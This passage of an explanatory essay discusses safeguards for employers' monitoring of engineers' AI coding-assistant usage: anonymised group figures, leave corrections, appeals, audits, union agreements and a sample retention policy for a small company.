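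Reporting averages barely hides the sixth person's total. The averages here are 52 and 52.4, and even if the company rounds both to 52, that person's total must lie between 47 and 56. Rounding the group totals to the nearest 50 works better. The reports would then give 300 and 250, and the sixth person's total could be anything from 1 to 99.

Many companies rely on a minimum group size, often five. This stops a reader from looking up a "team" of one or two people, but both groups in the example meet the minimum. A minimum doesn't help when everyone in a group has the same record. If a team of eight has no recorded use, for example, each member has none. It also fails when one person accounts for most of a total or is the only member of a category. GitHub's figures can be split by programming language, so if only one engineer in a team of eight writes Rust, the Rust row is that engineer's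 record.

GitHub's *Copilot Metrics API Organization Team Metrics* (2024) offered figures only for teams with at least five licence holders. This minimum limited what a customer could learn in August 2024, when Copilot's reporting service did not yet cover individuals. It limits much less now that administrators can download named records.

A company that wants anonymous team figures should keep its groups fixed for the whole period and apply its minimum group size both to every row and to the difference between any two published groups. If it hides one small team, it must also hide a second, because otherwise a reader can work out the hidden team's figures by subtracting the visible teams from the company total.

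### Lower targets and targets that expire

A lower target gives engineers less reason to submit junk queries to reach it. This safeguard has the best evidence, because junk queries fell sharply, though they did not disappear, after branches of the Chinese medical-device company halved the target. The effect on engineers could be larger or smaller.

An expiry date stops a company from keeping a learning incentive long after people have learned. The right date depends on the purpose. In *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, Kapani (2026) reports 78% adoption of Claude Code but only 50% daily use. If a company wants people to try the tool, it can record when each person has done so and end their requirement that day. A daily target would keep pressuring people who had tried the tool and found they needed it less often. One leader quoted by Kapani calls the gap a procurement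 problem disguised as an adoption problem, and if the company has bought the wrong tool, a target won't help.

Companies can also encourage AI use without counting tokens. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, suggested to SHRM that they hold competitions for the best use of AI, such as a hackathon, and share the winning ideas. He said people learn little from a usage leaderboard.

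### Taking leave out of the measurement period

Comparing people only over weeks they all worked removes the penalty for leave. *GitHub Copilot Metrics* describes a score that rates a user's engagement as high if they used Copilot on more than 80% of their work days and medium if they used it on 50–80%. If the software counts days of leave as work days, someone who used Copilot every work day for 14 weeks and was on leave for the other 12 weeks of a 26-week period would score 54% and drop from high to medium.

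Correcting for absence also conflicts with keeping usage data away from personnel records, because someone has to combine the two. The resulting file shows who was away and for how long, alongside their AI use. Personnel staff can reduce the risk by sending only the weeks that count for each person and treating holidays, training, illness and parental leave alike. A company that excludes usage data from ratings doesn't need the correction or the combined file.

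Even a perfect correction for leave does not help an engineer whose disability or assignment lowers their use of the coding assistant in the weeks they work. The argument for making the correction is based on arithmetic, since no court or arbitrator has yet decided whether leave affected anyone's score at Meta.

### Notice and access to one's own records

Workers can object to a measure only if they know about it. The Tech Guild's contract requires the Times to notify the union before using AI to track and assess engineers, according to the Miami Herald's *New York Times union sounds alarm on bosses' AI tactic*. The union says the company did not notify it. NewsGuild of NY (2026), the Tech Guild's parent union, says it asked on March 26, April 22 and May 6 for information about the company's use of AI, then filed two grievances and an unfair labour practice charge. A Times spokesperson told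 Sato that the company would respond in due course, as it had to more than 80 earlier requests.

Research on monitoring gives some support to notice, since workers' attitudes were better when employers monitored them openly. However, notice does not restrict what employers do next, and they can still rank workers by token use if they announce it.

Access to their own records lets engineers find mistakes that nobody else would notice, such as a month of work logged under a shared key or a client that stopped sending data. But an engineer's own total doesn't show how the company weighs it or how it compares with colleagues' totals. Access can also undermine a ban on using the figures in reviews. Engineers with high totals have a reason to mention them, and managers may then assume that anyone who stays silent has a low one. A company that gives engineers access should tell managers not to accept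 the figures as evidence, even when engineers volunteer them.

### Explanation and appeal

An engineer who is told they are 25% below an industry standard needs to know which companies and jobs the standard covers, which weeks were counted and whether the figure includes reviewing and design. They can then find an error or show that the comparison is unsuitable. An appeal has to go to someone who did not set the rating, understands the work and can change the result.

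American unions have asked for both protections. In proposals published by the City of San José, California, city unions ask that employees be able to use the grievance procedure to challenge decisions that involve automated systems. In its model contract language, AFGE, a union of federal government employees, calls it best practice to train managers on an AI program before they evaluate how staff use it. Such training would help with coding assistants, because a manager who has used one is more likely to know why a careful engineer might reject most of its edits.

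Appeals correct errors one person at a time. They do nothing for people who never learn that a figure counted or who fear annoying their manager. They also work better against wrong numbers than irrelevant ones, because an engineer can prove that the system missed 40 sessions but may struggle to persuade a committee that a correct count has little to do with the quality of their work. The Dutch judges who found Uber's human reviews inadequate considered whether the reviewers had knowledge and authority, which are sensible tests for an internal appeal too.

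### Independent audit

Auditors can check whether the other safeguards work in practice by looking at who opened named records, rerunning a layoff selection without the usage score, and comparing people who took leave with people who didn't. AFGE's model language would have government agencies assess the effects of their AI programs every year.

Audits that compare layoff rates work best at large companies. Suppose 8 of a company's 40 engineers took leave last year, and the company lays off four people, including two of the eight. The layoff rate is 25% for those who took leave and about 6% for the rest. Yet if the company had chosen four people at random, it would have picked at least two of the eight about one time in six. At a company 100 times as large, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. At the small company, an auditor will learn more from the written reasons for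 each decision and from the list of people who opened the records.

An employer that chooses and pays the auditor can also limit what the audit covers. It might ask whether the software calculates its score correctly, but not whether the company should use the score. The plaintiffs in the Meta case want a much broader audit.

### Agreements with unions and works councils

An employer can withdraw its own policy at any time, but it can't change a collective agreement alone. The strength of an agreement depends on its wording. Böckler Impuls' *Betriebsräte setzen den Algorithmen Grenzen* (2020) quotes a German works agreement under which the employer may use a system's performance data "neither directly nor indirectly" (in translation) for measures under employment law. "Indirectly" covers a dismissal based on a rating that low use had pulled down. The clause may still leave out ratings and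 bonuses that lead to no formal measure, so an agreement on coding assistants should name them. Another agreement in the article requires the company to analyse data without reference to individuals unless the two sides make a separate agreement for a particular case.

The American clauses are weaker. A 2025 contract for teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, quoted by the NEA, a national teachers' union, bars discipline or evaluation "solely on the basis of AI-generated data, metrics, or analytics". An employer can comply by giving one other reason. The clause might not cover token counts, since ordinary software counts the tokens and the AI only generates the activity being counted. The unions in San José likewise proposed that monitoring should not be the "sole basis for discipline".

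The Times Tech contract, which the union won after an eight-day strike, creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks. It can discuss a dashboard but not veto one, so the union has turned to grievances under other parts of the contract. The union CWA has also agreed with Microsoft on principles for AI at work, which cover staff at Microsoft's games subsidiary ZeniMax.

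German works councils have a veto in practice, but few of their agreements on AI are public. In *Praxisbeispiele KI*, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the trade unions, asks councils to send in their agreements on tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot and promises to analyse them confidentially. In one pilot agreement the foundation has described, Deutsche Telekom's works council settled which criteria the company's AI may use to match employees with vacancies and kept the final decision with people (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025)).

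Grasy's guide for the metalworkers' union IG Metall, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, lists tools that councils already use for other software: catalogues of permitted data, rules on who has access, limits on connections between systems, and a general ban with listed exceptions. These suit coding assistants well. A catalogue could, for example, permit monthly spending and the date of last use but leave out acceptance rates. Grasy warns that councils need to develop these tools further for AI rather than copy a template unchanged.

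Employers worry that negotiations will delay useful tools. The law firm CMS, in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, suggests a temporary agreement under which the council tolerates the introduction of AI while both sides monitor its use. That is a fair compromise if the temporary agreement already bars the use of individual figures in reviews. If it doesn't, managers may have a year of rankings before negotiations end.

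### Costs, misuse and people who need help

Employers may reasonably need to control token costs, investigate misuse and help people who have not taken up the tools. They can do all three without ranking engineers, because each purpose needs different data for a different length of time.

Cost is a serious concern. SHRM reports that Accenture recently asked staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails because of its cost. To control spending, a finance team needs each account's total for the current month and an alert when spending jumps, but not prompts, accepted lines or acceptance rates. Shopify, which already uses such alerts, has also replaced its leaderboard with a less competitive "usage dashboard", according to DORA. The finance team needs the names on the accounts until the company has paid the invoice and settled any disputes, which should seldom take more than two or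 three months. After that, totals by project are enough for planning.

Investigating misuse can require the most intrusive records, including prompt text and the commands an agent ran, but security staff need them only for the people and dates under investigation. GitHub keeps its audit log for 180 days, which is a sensible general limit because companies often discover breaches late. Staff can keep the relevant extracts for as long as a case lasts. Padding token use is harder to investigate. Manu Narayan, chief information officer at the software company GitLab, told LeadDev that it is difficult to tell whether someone sends a model a lot of text to climb a leaderboard or because the task requires it. An employer can avoid most of this problem by not rewarding token use.

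To help people who don't use the tools, a company needs only the date each person last used them, kept for as long as that person holds a licence. GitHub's advice on trials is to ask whether teams with low or inconsistent use need more guidance or resources. A company can use group figures to decide where to offer training, and send individual reminders automatically without copying in the manager. This approach will miss some people who would have benefited from help, but it lets engineers say that a tool doesn't work for them without putting their rating at risk.

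### A policy for a company with 40 engineers

Suppose a company has four product teams of eight engineers each, a platform team of five and a security team of three, which all use Copilot and Claude Code. The chief technology officer and the team managers decide ratings together, so none of them has an administrator role in either tool. A finance officer manages licences and bills, and one security engineer has access to the logs.

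| Record | Who sees it | Purpose | When the company deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's own figures | That engineer | Learning and finding errors | With the underlying records |
| Each person's monthly spending | Finance officer | Paying bills and checking unusual costs | 60 days after payment |
| Each person's date of last use | Finance officer | Withdrawing idle licences | When the person gives up the licence |
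| Agents' actions and any stored prompts | Security engineer, if a second person approves | Investigating a specific incident | After 180 days, or when the case and any appeal end |
| Quarterly figures for groups of eight | Everyone | Choosing tools and training | After two years |

Personnel staff see only the written findings of an investigation, not individual records. The group figures combine the platform and security teams, since a total for three people would reveal too much. That gives five groups of eight, which stay fixed for the quarter. The company publishes each group's median because one extreme user can dominate a total.

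The company can delete only its own copies of the records, and the finance officer could download many of them again from GitHub or Anthropic. The officer therefore notes the reason for every download, and the company's outside accountant checks these notes against the policy twice a year.

In reviews, managers talk about the work. A manager may tell an engineer that two releases needed urgent repairs because the tests missed a fault, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The manager is not allowed to tell the engineer that they are in the bottom quarter for AI use, or to praise them as one of the heaviest users, because praise for a high figure also sets a target. If the engineer brings up AI, the two can discuss how it helped or didn't, but the manager doesn't ask for usage figures or record them.

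### Testing the policy on an engineer who hardly uses AI

An engineer who maintains an old billing system has used Copilot three times in 90 days. After 30 days without use, an automatic message offers the engineer three choices: keep the licence, return it or spend an hour with a colleague who uses Copilot often. The engineer returns the licence, which saves the company $19 a month, and explains that Copilot keeps suggesting functions that the old system doesn't support. The finance officer passes the explanation, without the engineer's name, to the people who choose tools, although in a company this small they may guess who wrote it.

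At the review, the manager considers how reliable the billing system was, how quickly the engineer repaired faults and what colleagues said. The manager gives a good rating if the work was good. If repairs took far longer than agreed, the manager can say so and suggest training with AI as one possible remedy.

The manager could still suspect low use if the group's figures stayed the same while the engineer was away for a month, though quarterly medians make that hard to notice. The policy can also fail an engineer who would have benefited from the tool but ignores the message, because the manager may not find out for a year. A ranking would have identified that engineer, but it would have given the same low score to the one whose code the tool can't handle.

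The policy needs to change if the company rebuilds its process so that every code change must go through an agent. Managers could then expect engineers to follow that process, just as they expect them to get their code reviewed. They could check this from the changes themselves, without counting tokens.

### Testing it on an engineer with a very large bill

Another engineer usually spends about $300 a month on tokens, as most colleagues do, but this month's bill comes to $6,200. When spending passes $500, the tool pauses the engineer's agents and alerts the engineer and the finance officer. If an agent had been stuck in a loop overnight, changing its settings would resolve the matter, and the loss would be a few hundred dollars.

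In this case the engineer replies that the agents are moving the company's largest product to a new database. The project's manager approves the expense, and the finance officer charges it to the project. Group totals would have shown monthly spending rising from $2,400 to $8,300 and pointed colleagues towards this engineer, whereas the median is still about $300.

If the answer had instead been that the engineer was building an app to sell privately, the finance officer would have referred the case to the security engineer, who could have opened the logs for those dates once a second person approved. Personnel staff would have received the written finding, and the engineer under investigation could have responded to it before anyone decided on discipline.

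At the review, the manager may say that the database move finished early and cost $6,200, because the company approved that project. If the engineer had gone $2,000 over an agreed budget without telling anyone, the manager could raise that too, as with an overspent travel budget. The manager may not compare the engineer's token use with a colleague's, or treat the size of the bill as a sign of skill or waste.
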